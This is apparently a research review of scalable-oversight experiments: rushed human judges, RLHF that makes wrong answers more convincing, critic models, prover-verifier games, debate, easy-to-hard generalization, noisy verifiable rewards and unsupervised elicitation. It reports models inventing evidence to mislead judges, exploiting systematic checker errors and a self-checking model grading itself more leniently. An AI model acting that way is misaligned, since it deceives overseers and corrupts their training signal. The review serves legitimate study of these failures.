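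Searches of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of ILR and no direct successor. The evidence for it still comes from Ye and colleagues' own experiments.

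## Experiments with time-limited human judges

Small models may make different mistakes than people do, so Ye and colleagues repeated their comparison of DPO and ILR using online workers who had too little time to do the work well.

### Rushed workers as supervisors

The workers wrote demonstrations for 1,000 randomly chosen instructions from Alpaca, a collection of general requests to an assistant. They had one to two minutes for each and weren't allowed to search the web or ask a chatbot. A few very easy extra questions, such as how many times the letter R appears in "strawberry", screened out people who weren't paying attention. The student was Llama 3 70B.

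Each worker compared 50 pairs of answers, spending 30 seconds to a minute on each pair, and rated how strongly they preferred one answer. The researchers ran two rounds of each method and collected 1,000 comparisons per method in each round. ILR could replace at most 10% of the demonstrations per round. GPT-4o then judged the students' answers to a separate set of instructions.

ILR improved the student quickly in both rounds. DPO improved it slowly with a large β. With a small β, improvement was fast but then levelled off, which Ye and colleagues suspect was due to overoptimization. However, they collected DPO comparisons only for the student trained with β at 0.1, and reused them for the other values. In the second round, students with other values of β were therefore trained on answers they hadn't generated, which may also have limited their improvement.

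For more than 20% of the questions in each round, the workers were at least moderately confident that the model's answer was better than the human one. For example, one instruction asked for an explanation of "random forest", a machine learning method. One worker described a forest in nature that doesn't appear on maps, but the worker who judged the pair chose the model's correct explanation. Weak-to-strong generalization can therefore happen with human supervisors too, at least when their time is limited.

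The workers chose the model's answers less often in the second round. Ye and colleagues suggest that these answers may have become too complex to judge quickly, or that the models weren't consistently better than people. The decline probably didn't slow ILR, because the workers still confidently preferred at least twice as many model answers as the method could use.

This experiment tests flawed demonstrations better than flawed comparisons. Ye and colleagues note that the results most resemble their simulations with unreliable demonstrations and oracle comparisons. Even when rushed, people can apparently tell which of two answers to an everyday request is better. That would explain why DPO helped here but barely helped in the simulations with a weak judge. It is unknown whether ILR would still beat DPO if human judges were often wrong.

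GPT-4o's scoring may also have favoured the ILR student partly for its style or length. The workers' demonstrations were generally shorter than GPT-4's answers to similar instructions, and ILR replaced some of them with model-written text. The simulations on school mathematics didn't have this problem because they had an answer key.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Answers are harder to judge when they depend on a long text or a complicated program. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to notice. They gave people three minutes to check an answer about a long passage and ten minutes to check a program.

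The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. For each question, the researchers kept only the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of its problem's tests.

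The researchers started with 7-billion-parameter models that had undergone SFT and trained them with PPO, using three different rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from people's judgements of similar arguments.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programming, a program earned a reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

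The programming reward imitates human judges. In a pilot study, judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between two people's judgements (0.63) and higher than the correlation between human judgements and true correctness (0.49).

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. Approval is the share of answers judges considered correct. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers they accepted, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

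| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. In the reading task, judges chose between two options, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing. Even before RLHF they did only slightly better than guessing, which suggests three minutes was very little time for a passage of that length.

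The judges made at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions in both cases, and spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of the judges, depending on the setting, so the overall increase didn't come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often.

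The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but after RLHF the evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less often. Incorrect programs written after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so judges had to rely on the few tests they wrote. In one example, the program written after RLHF passed all of the judges' tests but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the APPS tests, but it was easy to read, and judges could quickly find its mistake.

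Wen and colleagues tried an automatic detector, a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in certain situations, but was little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF.

### Missing text in the training data

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and raised serious doubts about the reading experiments. They had originally wanted to extend the work, but when they reran the reading experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

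The training code had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the examples, and it rated the remaining text insufficient to determine the correct answer in 86–88% of them. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. The student could still learn to sound plausible, but it usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check whether it had.

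They then ran a corrected version with the general reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process longer texts, gave the full stories to both the student and the reward model, and had the student reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they reran the original setup, accuracy fell slightly while the reward rose.

Another run kept the new model and the reasoning step but removed the full text of the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement had come from access to the stories. But accuracy didn't fall as it had in the original setup, so Chandna and colleagues say that reward hacking had disappeared even without the full text. That conclusion depends on their definition of reward hacking, which requires accuracy to fall while the reward rises. Wen and colleagues' main concern was that approval rose while accuracy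 hardly changed. Only human judges could have shown whether the arguments in this run had become more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues report that the original researchers defended the missing text as realistic, because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer, and judges in earlier experiments on QuALITY hadn't seen the whole story either. They added that popular training software often shortens texts and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still consider the misleading behaviour unintended, but accept that people may disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues reply that the original paper never mentions these choices, and that the judges in the earlier experiments had other information to help them assess arguments.

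The critics reran only one of the three settings, partly because they had little computing power. They expect the same problem with the task-specific reward model, which also lacked access to the story. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged the dense programs that judges found hard to read. But most problem descriptions were complete, so missing text probably explains less of the effect there.

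Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human part of the study. Judges did accept more wrong answers from these models after RLHF, but it's uncertain whether they would after ordinary training. The corrected run suggests that RLHF can teach a student to answer correctly when the student has the information it needs and the reward model can check its answers. For questions too hard for both the student and the reward model, the original setup might be a better guide, although removing most of a story is a crude way to imitate difficulty.

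The critics accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback, such as GPT-4o. They question how often it happens in standard training on annotators' judgements.

### Critiques written by models

If judges overlook mistakes, another model could point them out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) used human examples to train models to criticize summaries that each covered one aspect of a text. One summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom but, according to the critique, should have mentioned that the setting was a video game.

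People found about 50% more flaws when they could see the model's critiques. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had written to be misleading, where the intended flaw was known. Judges who saw the critiques found those flaws 50% more often, which suggests that the higher overall count wasn't simply due to more trivial complaints.

Larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize, but they were also better at criticizing those answers. However, Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that the models' ability to explain a flaw was catching up with their ability to detect one. A critic may therefore recognize that an answer is bad without being able to tell the judge why.

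McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI later trained a stronger critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). To obtain code with known errors, they had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per example, so lack of time can't be the whole explanation. McAleese and colleagues attribute the missed bugs mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in the reviewers' knowledge and the difficulty of some bugs.

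CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, though not more thorough than CriticGPT's own, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did. Longer critiques tended to include more real bugs and more false alarms, and the researchers don't know which balance would produce the best training data.

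They also tested the critic on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. Whenever the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly low rating to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers.

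The difference between 24% and 6% probably overstates how much the critique helped people judge. The critic picked out answers that looked suspicious, and these were likely to contain more mistakes than a random sample. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. Still, the result shows that the critic can direct people to answers worth rechecking.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people fact-checking AI-written answers. People were more accurate with an AI assistant, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI rater's confidence worked better than using either alone.

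### Answers that are easier to check

Another approach is to train the model to write answers that people can check quickly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, first trained a model to get the right final answers to school mathematics problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. At the start, people could reliably tell correct solutions from wrong ones in 45 seconds. After training, they were slower and made more mistakes.

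The researchers then added a small model, the verifier, which scores solutions written by a larger model, the prover. Each round has two steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its training data include solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learns to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do.

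The next round starts with a new verifier, which also learns from the solutions that fooled the previous one. Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for the batch. In the version that worked best, the prover's reward was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it doesn't} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

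A solution fits the helpful role if it is correct and the sneaky role if it is wrong. In the helpful role, a correct but unconvincing solution earns −1, which trains the prover to write solutions that are clear as well as correct.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. Its final solutions were about as easy to judge as the original model's. However, it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. People seemed to find the sneaky solutions harder to spot as training went on, but the researchers warn that this result comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

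The verifier also became harder to fool. The researchers trained separate provers to exploit it, including one rewarded only for a high score, a setup that usually leads to overoptimization. That prover took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

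Encouragingly, solutions written for a small verifier were also easier for people to check. But the method needs an answer key, because both the verifier's training and the prover's reward depend on knowing which solutions are correct. Without one, a developer could only reward solutions for looking convincing, which is close to what happened in Wen and colleagues' reading experiments.

### Debate

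In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, which should help a judge who wouldn't notice them alone. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for a single answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge decides whether to accept it.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews three earlier experiments with human and AI judges and reports that judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. When a person played the consultant, judges made many of their errors because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Wen and colleagues' reading task was similar to consultancy because judges saw only one side of the argument.

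Kirchner and colleagues cite an experiment in which debates between people failed to make time-limited judges more accurate. Much of the evidence that debate helps comes from multiple-choice questions about short stories that the judges hadn't read. The debaters' advantage there is having read the story, which they can quote. A judge assessing a difficult proof, however, may be unable to follow it even with the whole text.

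More recent results are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the p-value for that increase, from 50.6% to 58.4%, is 1.0, so it provides no statistical evidence of carryover. Judges who were very confident after the debate were right more often, which could help a developer decide which judgements to use.

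The weaker AI judges in the same research didn't benefit from debate. If this holds more generally, simulations that use small models in place of people may underestimate how much debate helps human judges.

A stronger debater may also be harder to supervise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the supervisor and the system it oversaw, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

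### From better judgements to better models

Most research on critiques and debate measures how well people judge, without training a model on their judgements. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would run RLHF once with critiques for the annotators and once without, then compare the finished models. They considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models.

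They also say it might not, because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce new ones, which will be consistent if every annotator uses the same critic. Suppose that unaided annotators each choose the worse answer 25% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of five will be wrong about 10% of the time. If a critic reduces each annotator's error rate to 15%, but all five make the same mistakes because they are misled by the same critiques, the majority will be wrong 15% of the time. The combined labels will be worse even though each annotator is more accurate.

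The same problem can arise with one annotator per pair, because training reinforces mistakes that annotators share. Researchers would need to know which mistakes annotators still make with assistance, and how many, to predict the effect on the trained model. An assistant that shows evidence without a verdict may help, since people would be less likely to copy its errors.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to training by using debate to assign rewards to answers, the kind of signal that reinforcement learning would use. The judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument about that answer. Even a more accurate reward could still contain mistakes that training exploits.

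Ye and colleagues suggest combining ILR with methods that help people judge. A researcher could test this by giving some of the workers a critic and training a separate student on each group's choices. Alpaca would be a poor task for this test because the workers already judged its answers well without help.

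## Experiments on tasks harder than the supervisor can judge

Researchers can learn little from everyday requests about tasks that people can't judge. For harder tasks, they have mostly tried to avoid relying on human judgement of the answers. They train models on easier problems that people can label reliably, check the answers with a program, or use the model's own consistency in place of labels.

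### Training on easy problems

Researchers call it easy-to-hard generalization when a model learns from easy problems and then does better on hard ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this on four sets of questions, which covered school and college science, mathematics and general knowledge. They ranked the questions by measures such as school grade, expert rating and the number of reasoning steps. Their measure of success, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), compares three accuracies on the hard questions:

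$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{after easy examples} - \text{with no examples}}{\text{after hard examples} - \text{with no examples}}$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 58% after easy ones and 60% after hard ones, the SGR is 80%. Unlike the performance gap recovered (PGR), the SGR doesn't count what the model could already do.

For Llama 2 70B, the SGR was usually between 70% and 100%, even when the model saw only eight or ten examples in its prompt. It fell as the examples became easier relative to the test questions. On college science questions, the SGR was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

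Easy data can work better than hard data if the hard data contains more mistakes. When Hase and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the easy examples and 20% of the hard ones, a classifier built on Llama 2's activations did better on college questions after training on the easy examples. Such a gap in error rates is realistic, since experts answer at most about 72% of some graduate-level science questions correctly.

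Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether a model trained to judge solutions to easy problems can also judge solutions to hard ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, and treated levels 1–3 as easy and levels 4–5 as hard. Their judge was a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They trained it on labelled solutions to easy problems, then used it to score a language model's solutions to problems at every level.

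The judge was useful for choosing among many solutions. The researchers had a 34-billion-parameter model write up to 1,024 solutions to each problem, added up the judge's scores for each final answer and took the answer with the highest total. This gave 52.5% accuracy across all levels, while a majority vote among 256 solutions gave at most 46%. The advantage was larger on hard problems.

Training on the judge's scores helped much less with the hard problems, as these results for 7-billion-parameter models show:

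| Training | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems, first dataset | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, then PPO with the judge | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| SFT on easy problems, second dataset | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| The same, then PPO with the judge | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| SFT on all levels, second dataset | 51.7% | 13.7% |

The best model, in the fourth row, scored 34.0% overall and outperformed the model trained with SFT on all levels. But most of its gain came from easy problems. Judging by the overall scores, about 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% on hard problems means three more solved. The experiment is better evidence that a judge can recognize good solutions to harder problems than that a model can learn to write them.

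### How far easy-to-hard generalization reaches

A later test was less encouraging. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured difficulty by how thousands of language models had done on each question. They used the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \sigma(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})$$

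The Bradley-Terry model applies this same formula to the rewards of two answers. They sorted each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, finetuned a model on one level at a time and tested it on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions close in difficulty to the training questions. The benefit shrank as the difficulty gap grew, and with a large enough gap the model did worse than before finetuning. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Training only on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

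The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hase and colleagues compared easy training data with hard training data, and a model trained on easy data can achieve most of the gain from hard data even if that gain is tiny. Kordi and colleagues measured improvement over the model's original score, and their models had already been through post-training, which left less to gain. Some of their datasets were also small. For example, a tenth of the GSM8K questions they used is about 130 examples.

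Generalization to harder problems also depends on the training method. In the planning experiments in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on short problems improved performance on longer ones with every method except plain SFT, and reinforcement learning worked best. But there was almost no transfer when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, and performance sometimes fell. A model can therefore fail on a problem because its representation is unfamiliar, even if the problem isn't harder.

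Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty barely predict how difficult a problem is for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and most were close to zero. When supervision is unreliable, human difficulty determines how often the labels are wrong, while model difficulty affects how much the student can learn, so experiments that sort problems by only one of the two can't fully answer the question.

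### Automatic checks with a wrong answer key

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a program that checks the model's output. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. In programming, the checker runs tests on the model's code. People don't have to demonstrate or judge solutions, but they still have to supply the answer key or the tests.

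Most of the experiments use GRPO, which has the model write a group of answers to each problem and compares their rewards:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of 16 answers to a problem are correct, each correct answer has *A* = +1.73 and each wrong one has *A* = −0.58. If every answer gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

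In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to a chosen share of the training problems with the wrong answers the model gave most often. This does more harm than inserting arbitrary wrong answers, because the model would rarely give those, so training would rarely reward them.

Qwen and Llama models were trained on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, such as finding the largest island on a grid. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as they did with correct labels. The Qwen models kept improving on mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. The Llama models' results on those subjects, and the Qwen models' results on graph puzzles, got worse once about 50% of the labels were wrong.

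Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Some of the Qwen models had seen an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text, while graph puzzles are rare in typical pretraining data. During training, the Llama models earned almost as much reward with the wrong key as with the right one, which suggests they were just fitting whatever answers the key contained.

A model can learn mathematics from an answer key that is mostly wrong because the correct labels all reward sound reasoning, while the wrong ones reward unrelated answers to different problems. Wrong labels may also produce fewer updates. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time and gives its most common wrong answer 5% of the time. More than 99% of groups of eight answers will contain a correct one, but only 34% will contain that wrong one. If the key lists that wrong answer, the other 66% of groups earn no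 reward and produce no update.

### Improvement from random rewards

Another possibility is that some models improve regardless of the labels. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy checkers, the model's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

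The review describes three competing explanations for the gains from random rewards. The first is that clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of a piece of text, may strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen already tended to reason in the style of computer code, which worked well. The second is that the model had seen the test. Given the first 60% of each test problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a benchmark the models had not seen, only correct rewards brought stable gains. The third is that strong models improve under random rewards for other reasons, since the effect of clipping seems too small to explain the gains and some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

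*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged possible contamination. It also finds that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is and make little use of information in the rewards.

The prompts seem to matter as well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained OLMo 2 with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that a prompt can draw out useful behaviour by itself, and that random updates then sometimes reinforce it.

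This complicates Rahman and colleagues' result for Qwen on mathematics. If a model improves even when the rewards contain no information, improvement with 70% wrong labels doesn't prove that it learned from the correct 30%. Training the same model with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on the labels. The decline in Llama models as the labels got worse is easier to interpret, because random rewards did little for that model family.

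### Why examples of explicit reasoning helped

Rahman and colleagues also tried very small training sets and rewards that need no answer key. When Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was trained on eight mathematics problems, its reward kept rising for about 300 steps, and its accuracy on MATH problems rose by 29.7 points. Llama 3.2 3B reached its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained only 10.8 points. The difference may be partly because only the Llama model had already been through post-training.

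The researchers tested two rewards that the model generates itself. Majority voting rewards answers that match the model's own most common answer, and self-certainty rewards confidence. Only the Qwen models with extra mathematical pretraining improved with majority voting, except that another Qwen model improved at science at first, but it collapsed after about 500 steps as it learned to give the same answer every time. Self-certainty eventually made performance collapse in every setting.

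To find out what the failing models lacked, Rahman and colleagues had another language model judge whether the reasoning in each answer supported its conclusion. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning was judged to support its conclusion much less often than Qwen's, even when Llama's final answer was correct. A model whose answers don't depend on its reasoning can raise its reward by memorizing the training answers, while one whose answers do depend on it has to reason better, which also helps it on new problems.

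They then prepared Llama 3.2 3B in different ways before RLVR. They trained some versions on about 52 billion further tokens of mathematical text, then ran SFT on every version using the same 43,500 problems. The demonstrations showed either the full reasoning or only the final solution.

With eight problems or majority voting, only the models that had learned from full reasoning improved substantially, and the extra pretraining made their gains much larger. With 70% wrong labels, full reasoning wasn't enough without the extra pretraining. The model with both did best, but the one with extra pretraining and no reasoning in its demonstrations also improved modestly.

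This comparison covers one small model on one subject. The demonstrations were also reliable, because the researchers kept only those whose reasoning led to a correct final answer. Good demonstrations helped the model tolerate bad rewards, but the experiment didn't test whether it could cope when both were flawed, as they were for Ye and colleagues' students.

### When the checker makes systematic errors

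Rahman and colleagues chose the mislabelled problems without regard to the kind of solution they required. A real checker is more likely to make the same mistake repeatedly. If a checker accepts a share *p* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the average reward is *p* for a correct answer and *f* for a wrong one. If its errors are random, training still favours correct answers whenever *p* is larger than *f*, although the signal is weaker.

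A checker's average error rates can be misleading when its errors are systematic. For example, a checker might accept 95% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones, but the accepted wrong answers might all use the same trick, which always works. The trick would then earn an average reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for correct answers. Hard problems make this worse, because if the model can't solve a problem at all, the only answers that earn a reward are wrong ones the checker accepts, and everything the model learns from that problem comes from the checker's mistakes.

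Rahman and colleagues' experiment couldn't show this because they kept only problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. The programming experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues is a clearer example. Rewarding the model for writing programs that passed two simple tests made its programs more convincing but no more correct.

*Checking the Checkers* identifies three factors that determine the outcome: the structure of the checker's errors, whether the model can find an exploitable error, and training conditions such as duration and the supply of legitimate reward. A model that never exploits an error can't be rewarded for doing so. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B didn't exploit such an error even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did. More capable models may therefore be more vulnerable to the same faulty check.

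Splitting a check into parts can reduce random errors. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) turns each instruction into a checklist, with items such as "three bullet points" and "mentions Paris", and uses a language model to check each item separately. If the errors on different items are independent, they partly cancel out. Training on these checks improved a model's score by up to 11.1 points on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions when a program can verify compliance. But Dash and colleagues warn that a longer checklist can't fix a checker that consistently approves incomplete answers.

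Dash and colleagues found a particularly clear failure when the model checked its own answers. The model can then increase its reward either by writing better answers or by checking them more leniently. Without safeguards, its checking became more lenient, and its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps while its measured reward rose. They reduced the problem by continuing to train the checker on labelled examples and penalizing it for approving everything, but this again requires some reliable labels.

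### Using the model's own consistency

Unsupervised elicitation uses no outside labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, assume that a pretrained model already understands concepts such as truth and helpfulness, and look for a set of labels that fits one of them. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each possible set of labels the score

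$$U = \lambda \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples}) \;-\; \text{number of contradictions}$$

The sum is high when the model can predict each label *y* from the others. For example, if the labels mark correct solutions as true and incorrect ones as false, a model that has learned mathematics can infer the rule and apply it to the next solution. Labels that were all "true" would be just as predictable, so the method also penalizes contradictions, such as marking two different answers to one problem as correct. The constant λ sets the balance between the sum and the penalty.

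There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the search starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It resolves any contradictions and keeps changes that raise the score. It also keeps a few that don't, to avoid getting stuck. The researchers then finetune the model on the resulting labels.

Llama 3 models trained this way were as good at checking school mathematics and recognizing common misconceptions as models trained on correct labels. On Alpaca comparisons, they did better than models trained on crowdworkers' labels. Only one worker labeled each training pair, whereas the test used the majority label from four workers, so the method may have avoided some individual workers' errors.

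In the most relevant experiment, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right only 60% of the time, but the correct answers were known because the bloggers had reported their gender. The model was right about 80% of the time without any labels, the same as with correct ones. It did much worse when prompted with 48 human-labelled examples, barely half of which were labelled correctly. Weak human labels can therefore make a model less accurate than it would be without them.

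Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. However, the scores came from another reward model, which might have missed errors that a person or an answer key would reveal.

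The method fails when the desired concept isn't salient to the model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and described the task only as picking the better poem. The model did no better than chance.

### When another pattern is more prominent than the truth

A model can also learn the wrong concept when several fit the data. Labels that follow a writer's politics may be just as consistent as labels that follow the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), with methods that use no labels and with easy-to-hard methods. They included a variant of internal coherence maximization that needs less compute, but not the original.

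In one test, the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, picking the solution at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that agreement distracts the model more because it is a more prominent feature. On statements by politicians, nearly every method tracked political leaning more closely than the statements' accuracy, even when the question in the prompt was about accuracy.

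Most methods had trouble telling harmless computer commands from malicious ones when 99% or 100% of the training examples were harmless. A classifier trained only on easy statements comparing numbers did much better, but only with the larger of two models. Many methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

Canavan and colleagues tried combining unlabelled hard examples with labelled easy ones, hoping the easy labels would rule out the wrong concepts. This helped only sometimes. They worry most that a failure would go unnoticed. Developers use these methods when there are no correct labels, so they would have no way to tell that the model had learned to track politics instead of truth.

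### What each design needs from the pretrained model

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, separate training that makes a model's existing behaviour more reliable from training that expands what the model can do. They define a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can produce in practice, given a realistic number of attempts and amount of computation. All three designs have mostly tested elicitation, which stays within this support, but they require different things of the model:

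| Design | Source of reliable information | What pretraining has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Easy-to-hard | Correct labels on easy problems | An idea of correctness that also applies to hard problems |
| Imperfect automatic check | Enough correct checks, without a consistent error to exploit | Some correct answers among the model's attempts, and reasoning that leads to them |
| Unsupervised elicitation | The model's own consistency | The desired concept, in a form more prominent than its rivals |

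These requirements are hardest to meet on the tasks where people most need help. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can still learn from a good check if it makes enough attempts. If it never solves the problem, none of these methods gives it a correct solution to learn from directly, although training on related problems might eventually enable it to find one. Li and Liu suggest that search, tools and new information can expand what a model can do. Successful experiments on school mathematics provide little evidence about problems a model can't yet solve, because pretrained models can already solve many school mathematics problems.

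### The missing experiment on difficulty

All of these experiments use tasks whose answers someone can establish, because the researchers would otherwise have no way to score the model. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to unsolved scientific questions. The answer keys that experts write for the hardest tasks also often contain mistakes.

The blog posts come closest to a task harder than the supervisor can judge, because annotators were poor at judging them and the correct answers came from a source other than the annotators. Formal proofs and forecasts could work the same way, since a computer can verify a proof that annotators can't follow, and later events show whether a forecast was right. A researcher could collect flawed human labels on such tasks and still measure whether the trained model was right.

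These experiments also haven't varied difficulty on its own. Burns and colleagues changed the size of the supervisor, Ye and colleagues limited people's time, and Hase and colleagues changed the difficulty of the training data but started from correct labels. Comparing rushed workers on Alpaca with small models on GSM8K changes the task, the supervisor and the scoring at once.

A more direct experiment would keep the annotators, their instructions and their time limit the same, and vary only the difficulty of the problems:

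1. Take one kind of task with known answers, and sort the problems by how often these annotators solve them.
2. Have the same annotators write demonstrations and make comparisons at every level.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same pretrained model on each level's data, with SFT and then RLHF, and test it on new problems of that level.
4. Repeat the training with correct labels, and with correct labels that the researchers have randomly corrupted at the annotators' own error rate.

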